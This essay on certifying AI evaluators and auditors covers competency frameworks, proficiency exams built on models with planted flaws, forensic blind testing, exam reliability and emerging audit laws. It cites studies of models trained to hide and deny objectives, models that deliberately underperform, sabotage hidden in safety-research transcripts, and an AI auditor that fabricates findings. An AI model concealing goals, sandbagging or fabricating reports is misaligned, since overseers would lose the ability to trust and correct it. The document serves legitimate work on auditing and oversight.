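The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the government launched in June 2026 for an initial year, is responsible for writing the framework. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. The founding members include the national accreditation service, the national standards body and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the first year's work should produce a skills and competencies framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for evaluators' access to information.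 The members will also make recommendations on data standards and on how the profession should develop, including whether it should certify practitioners or register them. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK, the trade association that runs the consortium's industry advisory group, names AI auditing as the likely starting point for certification.

By late September 2026 there was still "no agreed competency framework", according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). This was the programme for a meeting at which practitioners were to test an emerging draft. The same week, Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, told a conference that career routes in AI assurance "are still developing" (O'Sullivan, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, 2026). She also said that four out of five BCS members wanted some form of recognised ethical training or certification in AI.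 BCS sells certifications, so it has an interest in that demand.

Other bodies are writing related frameworks. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* describes one for AI governance jobs, which the privacy association IAPP introduced in September 2026. The *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework*, which covers the general workforce, gives some idea of how long such documents last. It appeared in May 2024, and a draft third version has since made substantial updates across its competency domains. Some of those updates may only improve the presentation. Still, a body that expects to leave its core standard unchanged for a decade should treat the revision as a warning.

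### From tasks to competencies

Frameworks of this kind usually come from competency modelling, a method that businesses adopted for hiring, training and promoting staff. *Doing Competencies Well* (Campion, Fink and colleagues, 2011) defines a competency model as a collection of the knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics that people need to perform effectively. A job analyst builds up from the tasks that workers report, while a competency modeller usually starts with senior people and the organisation's goals and asks what qualities those goals require. The result is a short list of competencies that apply across many jobs. It often describes how each one develops from novice to expert, and may include qualities the organisation expects to need in future.

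If the goal is for buyers to be able to rely on an evaluator's report, a competency modeller might derive the competency "distinguishes what the evidence shows from what it suggests". A job analyst would be more likely to list tasks such as reading transcripts, calculating confidence intervals and writing a section on limitations. If testing methods changed completely, the competency could still apply even though the task list would be obsolete.

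Sanchez and Levine (2009), in *What is (or should be) the difference*, argue that job analysis and competency modelling have fundamentally different goals. Raymond (2018), in *Integrating Competency Modeling with Traditional Job and Practice Analysis*, explains that job analysis documents what people do at work, while competency modelling tries to influence it. Trying to influence the work is an advantage in a young field, because a competency model can require a check that few evaluators perform yet and that a job analysis survey would therefore give little weight. But the people who write the model can also require whatever they favour, with no survey to check their choices against.

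Competency modellers have often been careless about evidence. A task force of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology compared competency modelling with job analysis on ten criteria and preferred competency modelling on only one, its link to business goals. Campion and colleagues later went back to six of the experts the task force had interviewed, and rigour was still a concern. Campion's team recommends borrowing job analysis methods, and combining fundamental competencies that apply across jobs with technical ones for a particular job. They acknowledge that their advice rests on experience rather than experiments.

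### One competency in two parts

Raymond advises tying every competency in an exam to specific work activities. A certifying body for AI evaluators could do this and also separate the parts of each competency by how long they are likely to last. The invented example below covers one competency, judging whether a result means what it appears to mean.

| Part | Text | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
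| Lasting statement | Looks for ways in which a result could have come about without the ability under test, checks the likeliest, and reports any that remain | When experts find a fault in the statement itself |
| Observable indicators | Names rival explanations before reporting; describes a check that would separate them; claims no more than the checks support | When evidence shows that evaluators make different mistakes |
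| Annex for January to June 2027 | Reads transcripts for answers the model found online; repeats the run without internet access; searches for signs that the model recognised the test | At expiry, or sooner if models start to get answers in other ways |

Suppose developers stop giving evaluators full transcripts and offer only summaries. The annex's instruction to read transcripts becomes useless, and a panel has to replace it, perhaps with a comparison between familiar and newly written tasks. The lasting statement and the survey that established its importance need no change, so the body can defend new questions by showing which statement they fall under.

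A small panel could revise the annex without a new survey, which would remove most of the delay between studying the job and examining people on it. If the panel wrote new questions within a month and used them for six months, on average 80 per cent of the technique questions would be current, compared with 21 per cent for the ordinary calendar under the same model. But there would be a weaker check on the panel, whose dozen experts, many with ties to AI companies, would decide twice a year which techniques count as competent practice. The body could limit their influence by publishing each annex with the panel's reasons and inviting objections before the next one.

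### Keeping certified people current

Adding new questions to an exam does not update the knowledge of people who have already passed it. At the rate in the model, half of an evaluator's techniques would be out of date a year after she earned an endorsement if she learned nothing new. On average, 72 per cent of what she had learned would be current over the life of a one-year endorsement, compared with 42 per cent for a three-year one.

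Many professions try to keep practitioners up to date through continuing education, which requires them to log a set number of hours of courses or conferences. It costs little to run and suits a fast-moving field, since a course can cover a technique before anyone has written an exam question about it. But logged hours show attendance rather than learning. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund and colleagues, 2021), a large review of trials in health care, found that such training raised compliance with desired practice by about 7 percentage points compared with no training. A certifying body could not infer from this modest gain that any particular person was up to date.

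American medical boards, which certify specialist doctors, have moved from an exam every ten years towards frequent short assessments, an approach called longitudinal assessment. In 2016 the American Board of Anesthesiology replaced its ten-yearly exam with 30 online questions a quarter, giving doctors one minute for each. The American Board of Internal Medicine introduced its own version in 2022 as an alternative to the long exam. It also set 30 questions a quarter, but allowed four minutes for each and let doctors look things up. Doctors saw the correct answer to most questions immediately, and the board decided after five years whether they had passed.

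There is good evidence that repeating questions helps doctors remember the answers. In *The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2025), Price, Wang and colleagues studied 26,258 family doctors and trainees who answered questions each quarter. For a randomly chosen group, they repeated missed questions in later quarters. On a final attempt at those questions, this group got 58 per cent right, compared with 43 per cent for those who had not seen the repeats. On new questions about the same points, the scores were 58 and 52 per cent. The experiment shows that people retain and partly generalise what the questions teach, but not that they keep up when the right answer changes, which is the main worry for AI evaluators.

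For that purpose, the speed of the format matters more than the repetition. A board can write a question about a new technique and send it out the next quarter, with an explanation that teaches the technique to anyone who gets it wrong. But small batches give imprecise scores. If an evaluator could answer 70 per cent of all possible questions, her score on 30 of them would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Over four quarters and 120 questions, the error would fall to about 4 points. A body for AI evaluators could use each quarter's score as a warning and decide on renewal once a year, though by then some of the earliest questions would be out of date.

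Each endorsement also adds work. Six endorsements with 120 questions each would need 720 new questions a year, or 1,080 drafts if a third failed in trials, compared with 45 drafts for the yearly exam in the earlier example. If each endorsement had its own panel of 15 to set the passing score, the body would need 90 panellists. It would do better to start with one or two endorsements, probably in capability evaluation and cybersecurity, where buyers already ask for the work and more people can do it.

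### Whether lasting skills can be examined

The main objection is that the skills most likely to last are also the hardest to examine. Raymond gives the example of a Canadian framework for doctors, which expects them to "appreciate the possibility of competing interests" between the communities they serve and other populations. It is unclear what a doctor who failed to appreciate this would get wrong. Experts asked to write questions on "collaboration" could produce almost anything. Competencies also overlap, which makes it hard to say what a question is testing. Survey respondents tend to rate nearly all of them as very important, whatever the job. One review found many of the same competencies listed as essential for ten different health professions, so exams based strictly on those lists would be much the same for dentists and pharmacists.

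Raymond adds that competency models describe superior performance, while a credential is supposed to establish a safe minimum. A framework for AI evaluators could easily end up describing superior performance too. For example, "Anticipates new kinds of model failure" describes an excellent evaluator, and a body that required this would certify very few people.

Defenders reply that observable indicators solve most of these problems. Morgeson (2004) points out that tasks are usually specific, concrete and directly observable, whereas abilities are often less so. An examiner should therefore ask whether a candidate named a rival explanation and described a check that would rule it out, rather than whether the candidate is sceptical. Raymond reports a case in which broad categories did support an exam. Twenty-five veterinary experts sorted more than 100 work activities by similarity, and analysts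 used the results, with further expert review, to build the competency framework for the North American veterinary licensing exam. Because the competencies were based on the activities, question writers knew what each one meant.

This reply answers the charge of vagueness, but an indicator specific enough to examine often depends on a particular way of working. For example, "reads the transcripts before reporting a score" is easy to assess but goes out of date as soon as there are no transcripts to read. A body that defines its lasting skills more precisely may therefore find that more of them belong in the annex.

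A test can avoid this problem by explaining the technique in the question, so that candidates supply only the reasoning. Suppose a developer reports that a safety update cut harmful answers, as counted by an automatic monitor, from 20 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. In the same week, the developer changed the setting that determines which answers the monitor flags. The candidate must choose the check that would best show whether the update worked. The best answer is to run the old and new models on the same prompts with the monitor at the same setting. A candidate needs no experience of the monitor to see this, and the question would still be fair if evaluators later stopped using such monitors.

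Someone who reasons well on a written exam may not reason as well about an unfamiliar technique. Research on university students is fairly encouraging. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, found that graduate training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' statistical and methodological reasoning, while training in chemistry did not. The test problems included everyday situations outside the students' own subjects, so the skills had transferred. But those students had years of practice with uncertain evidence, and a candidate who crams for an exam may gain much less.

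Lasting skills also transfer only so far, since a good statistician who has never tested a language model may not think to check whether it looked up the answers. The core certificate would therefore mislead buyers who took it as proof that its holder could evaluate a current model. A certifying body could prevent this by reserving the title "certified AI evaluator" for people with at least one current endorsement, and giving others who pass the core exam a statement saying only that they passed it.

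The certifying body could also test whether the core skills help with new work before relying on the split. When a new technique appears, the body could spend a day teaching it to people who had passed the core exam, some with high scores and some with low ones, then ask them to find the faults in an evaluation that used it. If the high scorers found no more faults than the low scorers, the core exam would be measuring something that lasts but is of little help with new work.

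## The case for testing evaluators on evaluation work

Asking people to find the faults in an evaluation would be a good way to check whether a written exam measures anything useful, and could also replace the exam. A certifying body would give each candidate an AI system, or the records of an evaluation, with a planted fault. The candidate would pass by finding the fault and reporting it correctly. This is a proficiency test, in which practitioners work on a case whose answer the organisers already know.

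Suppose a developer says its model refuses 98 per cent of requests for help with computer attacks. The candidate gets the model, the transcripts behind that figure and half a day to write a report. Without telling her, the organisers have altered the automatic grader to count every answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, even if the model then gives the help. A good report would identify the fault, give examples and estimate the true refusal rate, with its uncertainty. The exercise tests whether she notices the problem without being prompted, as she would have to at work, whereas a multiple-choice question about automatic graders would tell her where to look.

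Supporters' best argument is that such an exam can keep up with changes in the work. The answer key describes the planted fault, so it stays correct whether candidates read transcripts by hand, write a script or use a tool that did not exist when the organisers built the case. When AI systems change, the organisers can plant a similar fault in a newer system without surveying the profession again.

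### The "Certified Evaluation Professional"

Kalkar and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind in November 2026. Experienced evaluators would take proficiency tests, as forensic scientists do, to show that they can design evaluations, apply methods, interpret results and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. Where feasible, the organisers would hide some tests in routine work to find out whether people who do well on a test they know about also do well in their ordinary work. Accredited certification bodies would run the tests under ISO/IEC 17043, which sets requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistency of organisations that run proficiency tests.

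Kalkar and colleagues also suggest a credential called "Certified Evaluation Professional", modelled on the IAPP's certification in AI governance. Holders would renew it periodically, as holders of the IAPP's main privacy credential do every two years, and could specialise by sector or region. They do not say how many cases a candidate would face, how examiners would mark them, or whether anyone would have to pass a proficiency test to earn the credential. The scheme's usefulness depends on those details, and forensic laboratories have already had to work out several of them.

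### Open and blind tests in forensic laboratories

Accredited forensic laboratories must take proficiency tests. Most of these tests are open, meaning that examiners know they are being tested. Critics commonly object that open tests are easier than casework. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, point out that test samples differ from real evidence in their packaging and paperwork, and that knowing about the test may inflate examiners' accuracy. In a 1977 national study, laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on samples they took for real evidence than on declared tests. That study is old, but Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, cite several later critics who also found open tests too easy.

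In a blind test, people get no warning that they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes as one of the largest crime laboratories in the United States, introduced blind tests in 2015 and gradually extended them to six sections. Staff from a separate quality division invent a suspect, choose a street address from an online map and obtain a real police case number. Police officers let them submit requests in the officers' names. For fingerprint cases, staff register their own prints under aliases, but only in the local database, to keep fake records out of the state and federal ones. By 2018 the centre was aiming for blind cases to equal 5 per cent of each section's monthly casework.

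The centre submitted 973 blind cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018. Its analysts had completed 901 by then, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. In 40 of the 901, firearms examiners knew they were repeating a colleague's comparison without seeing the result. Excluding these gives a fairer detection rate of 51 in 861, or 6 per cent. Clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer's, fingerprints in odd places on a crowbar and a gun from the laboratory's own collection. The centre rewards a correct detection with a gift card and charges a dollar for a wrong one. It uses the analysts' reasons to make later cases more convincing.

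This record suggests a failure rate well under 1 per cent for cases like these. But a credential has to separate competent examiners from incompetent ones, and a test that everyone passes can't do that. The results also reflect the laboratory's performance rather than any individual's. In the firearms section, for example, every reported comparison is the joint conclusion of two examiners. The programme is therefore a better model for checking that certified people still work carefully than for deciding whom to certify.

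Hidden tests would be harder to arrange for AI evaluators. A fake engagement would need a developer willing to take the role of the Houston police, and a model that the evaluator had no reason to suspect. An employer could more easily slip a few doctored transcripts into a real batch and remove them before the results went to the client. This would show whether an evaluator reads transcripts attentively, but would show little about whether she can plan a test or judge what it proves. Supplies for hidden tests cost little in most of Houston's sections, but Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to maintain a hidden testing programme.

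### A practical exam in computer security

Computer security has open tests that individuals can take to earn a credential. OffSec, a company that trains and certifies security testers, began offering its AI Red Teamer exam in July 2026. Candidates have 24 hours to break into a simulated company network that uses AI, and another 24 hours to submit a report. According to OffSec's exam guide, the network has ten machines. Six form two chains of three, in which breaking into one machine opens a route to the next, and both chains lead to a central server. A separate machine has an AI weakness, and the other two have no intended weakness and carry no points. Candidates need 75 points out of 100 to pass. The report must let a competent reader repeat every attack by copying and pasting, and candidates can lose all the points for a target they document badly.

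OffSec learned from its older certification, the OSCP, how much the arrangement of tasks matters. Forty of the exam's 100 points depended on a group of connected machines. Candidates first had to exploit an unrelated weakness to reach the group, and they scored none of those points unless they then completed all of it. OffSec changed this because people who could not get past the first step could not show what they knew about the rest. In an exam for AI evaluators, a candidate who misjudged the threat model in the first hour could likewise lose every later mark. The organisers could avoid this by marking each candidate's threat model and then giving everyone the same one to work from.

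Even a realistic exam leaves out much of the job. *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025), from the security firm SpecterOps, notes that candidates work alone and talk only to the invigilator. Most real engagements involve at least two consultants, who deal with the client's managers and engineers throughout. Security testing is also easier to grade than AI evaluation. OSCP candidates prove a break-in by retrieving the contents of a hidden file, which an examiner can check in seconds, but an evaluator who concludes that a model's safeguards are unreliable has no comparable proof to submit.

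### Models with planted flaws

Researchers have begun to build test cases that an exam for AI evaluators might use. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and others, four teams examined a model that had a hidden objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Each team succeeded or failed as a whole on a single model, so the exercise could not show which members were good auditors. *AuditBench* also cites another 2025 exercise, in which auditors who could only question models from outside could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. Scores on such cases depend on access as well as skill, so an exam would have to give every candidate the same access.

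AuditBench is a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. Each behaviour comes in four versions, which differ in how the researchers trained the model to have it and to deny it. AI agents did the auditing, partly because people cannot take the same test again once they know the answer. On average the agents found the behaviour in 51 per cent of attempts on the easiest version and 22 per cent on the hardest, although the behaviours were the same. A certifying body therefore can't judge how hard a model is to audit from a description of its behaviour and would have to try out every version.

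Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a 2025 study of 33 altered models, found that training a model narrowly leaves signs in its internal activity. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that these signs help auditing agents work out what the training was for. Candidates could therefore pass by learning to spot tampering, much as Houston's analysts spotted neat handwriting. Organisers can reduce the problem by copying mistakes that real evaluators have made, such as a badly written grader, because this doesn't require altering the model.

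The closest thing to a trial of such an exam with human candidates had discouraging results. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people carried out 104 audits with AI assistance and fully identified a planted fault in only 17 per cent of the cases where they encountered one. Auditors who reported more experience did not clearly score higher. Experience may help little with this task, but the data may also be too limited to reveal a real difference, since only 15 people answered the questions about experience and each auditor completed between one and ten audits.

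### How many cases an exam needs

When an exam has few cases, a candidate's result depends heavily on which ones she happens to get. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI agent with and without an extra tool. Without the tool, the agent identified a model's habit of withholding information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, and its habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 17 of 64. With the tool, which provided summaries of automated test conversations, it found the first habit in 37 runs and the second in 41. If the two versions of the agent had been candidates, the one without the tool would have scored higher on an exam with only the first case but lower on an exam with only the second.

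Generalisability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, separates the sources of such variation. Suppose a trial shows that lasting differences in skill account for 20 per cent of the variation in candidates' scores on a single case. Another 60 per cent comes from individuals being better at some cases than others, and the remaining 20 per cent from markers and chance. These figures are invented. If every candidate takes the same *n* cases and *m* markers grade each report, the reliability of the total score, from 0 to 1, is

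20 ÷ (20 + 60 ÷ *n* + 20 ÷ (*n* × *m*))

Reliability is 0.20 with one case and one marker. Having four markers grade that case raises reliability only to 0.24, whereas using four cases with one marker each raises it to 0.50. A certifying body should therefore pay for more cases before it pays for more markers.

With one marker per case, the calculation reduces to the older Spearman–Brown formula. If a single case has reliability *r*, an exam of *k* similar cases has reliability

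*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Cases | Single-case reliability 0.1 | Single-case reliability 0.2 | Single-case reliability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

A common minimum reliability for decisions about individuals is 0.80. If a single case has a reliability of 0.2, the exam needs 16 cases to reach that level. Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors 90 minutes of working time per case, so 16 cases would take 24 hours at that pace. The exam would have to be longer if candidates received different cases, because some people would get harder ones. If differences in difficulty added twice as much variation as differences in skill, the exam would need 24 cases, or 36 hours, for the same reliability.

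Splitting a case into smaller questions does not solve the problem. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI system looked for planted flaws in 24 medical models, three times each, and succeeded in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the researchers treated the results as 24 observations rather than 72. Five questions about the same faulty grader would overlap similarly, since a candidate who missed the fault would probably get most of them wrong.

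Shorter cases would help more. Sixteen half-hour cases fit into a long day, though they would leave out the planning and slow investigation that take up much of a real engagement. Evaluators could also spread their cases over several years, with a provisional certificate in the meantime. Hidden tests alone would accumulate too slowly. At Houston's rate, an evaluator with 20 engagements a year would meet one hidden case a year and need 16 years to complete the set.

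Leaks also do more damage to a long exam. OffSec forbids candidates to discuss its exams, but one person who breaks such a rule can reveal a whole case, which is worth as much as six questions in a written exam of 100. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, and Shenoy and colleagues their research records, so these materials are better suited to practice than to an exam. Six sittings a year with 16 new cases each would require 96 cases. Assuming each case takes 50 hours to build and try out, that is 4,800 hours a year, about as many as CompTIA puts into an entire new exam. The organisers could save work by reusing old faults in new settings, but candidates who had seen a list of the faults would know what to look for.

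### Marking the reports

Examiners can mark a multiple-choice exam mechanically, but a report may be partly right. Shenoy and colleagues gave half credit for incomplete diagnoses, which reversed the order of two AI auditors. On complete diagnoses alone, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 25.8. With half credit, Astra scored 32.6 and Sol 31.8. These gaps are small, but so are the gaps between candidates near a passing score. The body should therefore publish its rule for partial credit before the exam and base it on the consequences of a candidate's report. In the faulty-grader case, a candidate who reports that the refusal rate is too high but can't say why still protects the client from a false claim, and deserves more credit than one who criticises the grader but endorses the figure.

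Candidates could also pass by guessing. In AuditBench, an agent succeeded if any of its ten predictions matched the hidden behaviour. That rule is reasonable for comparing tools, but in an exam a candidate could pass by listing every fault she knew of. The organisers could instead ask candidates to rank their findings. The AI system that audited medical models ranked the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs in which it found the flaw.

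Some cases should have no planted fault, because evaluators can also fail by condemning sound systems. Shenoy and colleagues asked auditors to estimate the chance that someone had tampered with the work. The auditors put it at 50 per cent or more in 30 of 55 audits of altered work and in 17 of 49 audits of sound work. The untampered machines in OffSec's exam add realism but don't affect scores. An exam for evaluators should score such cases, giving marks for clearing a sound system and deducting them for false findings.

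Examiners would have to investigate an unexpected finding before deducting marks, since the answer key may be incomplete. The test networks in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) had a flaw that nobody had planted, which made them wrongly approve about a quarter of one kind of request. In Houston, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The quality staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

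Another difficulty is that candidates can avoid errors by never committing to an answer. By June 2021, Houston's firearms examiners had completed 51 blind cases with no false matches or false exclusions. But in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer, or 43 per cent, they reported that the evidence was inconclusive. Neuman and colleagues counted these reports as satisfactory, which is defensible because the centre had deliberately included poor-quality evidence. Under the same rule, though, an AI evaluator could answer "inconclusive" to everything and never be marked wrong. The test's organisers would have to decide in advance how much a competent person could conclude from each case, perhaps by having several experts try it without knowing the answer.

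### Whether candidates may use AI

OffSec bans AI chatbots in the current version of its OSCP exam because it treats them as help from a third party. In its AI Red Teamer exam, it encourages candidates to use AI at every stage and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely hard. Allowing AI is closer to how evaluators work, and invigilators would struggle to enforce a ban over many hours of practical work. But if candidates can use AI, their results may reflect the software's competence rather than their own.

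Shenoy and colleagues' results illustrate this danger. Their human auditors could run experiments and were given two AI-written audits of each case. They scored 25 per cent on the most important faults, counting half credit, while the AI-written audits alone scored 28 per cent. Newer models that became available after the study's cut-off for AI assistance did better. Claude Fable 5.1, working alone and without running experiments, scored 44 per cent on those faults. With so few cases, some of these gaps could be due to chance, but there is no sign in the scores that the human auditors improved on the AI-written audits they were given.

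A certifying body could first run every case through the best available models and use only the cases that the models fail without a person's help. It would have to repeat the check before each sitting, because a case that was hard for AI in June might be easy by November. It should also supply the same models to everyone, so that candidates with more money don't get better assistance.

As models improve, they may miss few of the faults that people can find. The exam could then focus on supervising AI auditors. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, asked an AI model to find errors they had inserted into academic papers. When it received too many papers at once, it confidently reported errors that were in none of them, including a "telepathic squirrel". A candidate might receive three AI-written audits that contradict one another and have an afternoon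 to work out which findings are real. Evaluators increasingly need this skill, and a candidate who simply trusted her own AI assistant would risk accepting fabricated findings, which is the risk the exam is meant to test.

### Choosing the cases

An exam made of realistic cases can still misrepresent the job. Fathom reports that the work of outside evaluators "varies enormously": some try to break systems, some bring in doctors or hiring managers to judge them, and others build testing platforms for clients. Sixteen cases can't cover this range. Organisers will be tempted to choose the faults that are most interesting or easiest to plant, and technical experts might fill the exam with hidden objectives but never include a wrong version number in a developer's records. The organisers would need evidence that their cases represented the work.

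Before they built anything, Houston's staff did a small job analysis, studying which kinds of evidence, packaging, offences and requests were common in each section's casework. A body for AI evaluators could begin by reviewing a few hundred past engagements and asking practitioners which mistakes had done the most harm. It might then assign 6 of its 16 cases to faulty tests, 4 to conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and 3 to records that contradict a developer's policy, and make the other 3 sound. This is an exam blueprint with cases in place of questions, and content validity matters as much here as in a written exam.

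Such a blueprint would probably last longer than a list of techniques. But the body would have to study the job again when evaluators began to face a new kind of problem, and it could not detect that change from exam results if everyone kept passing.

The organisers can also plant only faults they know how to recognise. Kalkar and colleagues caution that an evaluator's skill with a method does not show that the method can support her claims. If current techniques all miss some natural flaw in AI models, the flaw will be missing from the answer keys too, and evaluators could earn perfect scores without being able to find it.

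## The case for qualifying organisations and inspecting their work

The hospital engagement needed a tester, a security specialist and an auditor, and none of them could have written the final report alone. Even if all three had held personal certificates, the audit could have failed because their firm allowed too little time, let the developer narrow the scope or sent out the report without having a second person review it. Some people therefore want to set competence requirements for the whole firm and check them by inspecting its work. On this view, personal credentials can help a firm show that it has suitable staff, as in the tiered scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, but the firm is responsible for the result.

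This approach suits a job that keeps changing. A firm can hire a new kind of specialist as soon as its clients' models require one, and a regulator that holds the firm responsible doesn't have to list the techniques an evaluator must know this year. But a firm can keep its name and accreditation after losing the people who earned them, for example if five of its six technical testers leave for an AI company. Somebody therefore has to keep checking the firm's current staff and recent work, and most existing rules leave that to the company being audited.

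### What current rules require

| Rule | Force | Timing | Who judges the evaluator's competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Mandatory for the largest developers | Audits from January 2028 | The developer, when it hires |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary for developers | Criteria due by January 2028 | A state agency |
| California AB 1405 | Mandatory for anyone selling certain AI audits | January 2029 | Nobody named in the official summary |
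| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; developers choose to sign | Published July 2025 | The developer, when it hires |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | The developer, when it hires |

Illinois has the strictest of these rules. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (the most advanced AI models). A firm could meet the experience requirement by having hired such people, whether or not it used them well. The audit provisions don't specify how to demonstrate competence or make anyone responsible for approving an auditor in advance. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have written standards with almost that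 name, but evaluators have no agreed equivalent for testing frontier models.

An auditor who does a poor audit under the Illinois AI safety act faces little risk of punishment by the state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but these fall on developers, for example when they fail to have the audit done. The act does require each audit report to list the people involved, describe the methods and the information they reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. A regulator that later wanted to inspect audits would therefore know whom to question.

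Law firms are warning clients that suitable auditors will be scarce. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The firm suggests that developers consider cybersecurity auditors who could learn about frontier models before 2028. These auditors would have much to learn because, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an AI audit involves judging catastrophic risks and whether a developer's safeguards work in practice, which goes beyond the compliance exercises most companies know.

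California has put a state agency in charge of deciding who is competent to audit AI systems, but has not yet defined competence. The final text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates independent verification organisations, auditors that the state has designated as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. When the agency writes the criteria for designation, it must consider whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", and it must revise the criteria as technology and practice change. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and designated organisations must summarise their methods every year. The agency's procedures for withdrawing a designation must take account of misleading audit reports and of conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's competence. However, the law does not require the agency to examine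 finished audits, so it might learn of bad work only if somebody complains.

Developers do not have to use these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers have some reason to take part, because a court hearing a claim about harm from an AI system can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a commission on AI standards and safety. The legislature dropped the commission, leaving the agency to identify suitable standards with the help of working groups.

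A companion law, AB 1405, will make it illegal to sell or conduct certain AI audits without registering. The official summary, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), describes detailed duties of independence and a way for the public to report misconduct, but it mentions no exam, minimum experience or other proof of skill. Registered auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, and buyers could easily mistake it for a sign of competence.

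The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is more specific about people. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to use evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The code lists three indications of expertise: a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a widely used evaluation method for that risk; or three years of applied work in a relevant field. Under ISO/IEC 17024, these are all qualifications rather than competence. Signatories should also bring in "adequately qualified" independent evaluators, but may go without if an early search finds none. That exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a strict view of who qualifies can then leave a developer with no outside evaluator.

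The White House accord of September 2026 has the nearest deadline and the least detail. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: the developer's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

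The accord also leaves the auditor's job unclear. It calls for an assessment of controls, but according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An audit firm could do much of the controls assessment, but monitoring a model's safety would need people who can test models. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry requirements. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct the assessments or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour.

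### How accreditation examines a firm's staff

Accreditors already have a way to make "demonstrated competence" specific. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to write down the education, training, technical knowledge, skills and experience that each role needs. The laboratory must then keep records of how it judged each person, authorise particular people for particular work, and continue to monitor them. The standard doesn't name the skills, because it covers laboratories that test anything from drinking water to steel. Each laboratory decides what its own tests require and justifies that decision to the accreditor.

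The accreditor sends a lead assessor and technical assessors who know the type of testing. They interview staff, watch them carry out tests and trace finished reports back to the raw data. At the firm that tested the hospital model, an assessor might start with the reported success rate of 58 per cent and ask to see the 50 transcripts. The assessor could then ask who had authorised the tester to write new tasks, how the firm knew the tasks measured the right ability, and how often the automatic grader had agreed with the specialist. The assessor would also find out if the only person who could answer these questions had left in spring.

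A fixed list of approved tests would go out of date as quickly as an exam. Accreditors can avoid this by granting a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change its methods within a field without applying again. To get one, the laboratory must show that it can choose a new method, check that it works and decide who is ready to use it. For a firm of AI evaluators, flexible scope is probably the most valuable feature of laboratory accreditation, because the accreditor examines how the firm copes with change. It also requires a good deal of trust between visits, since the international rules for accreditors allow up to two years between assessments of a representative sample of a laboratory's work.

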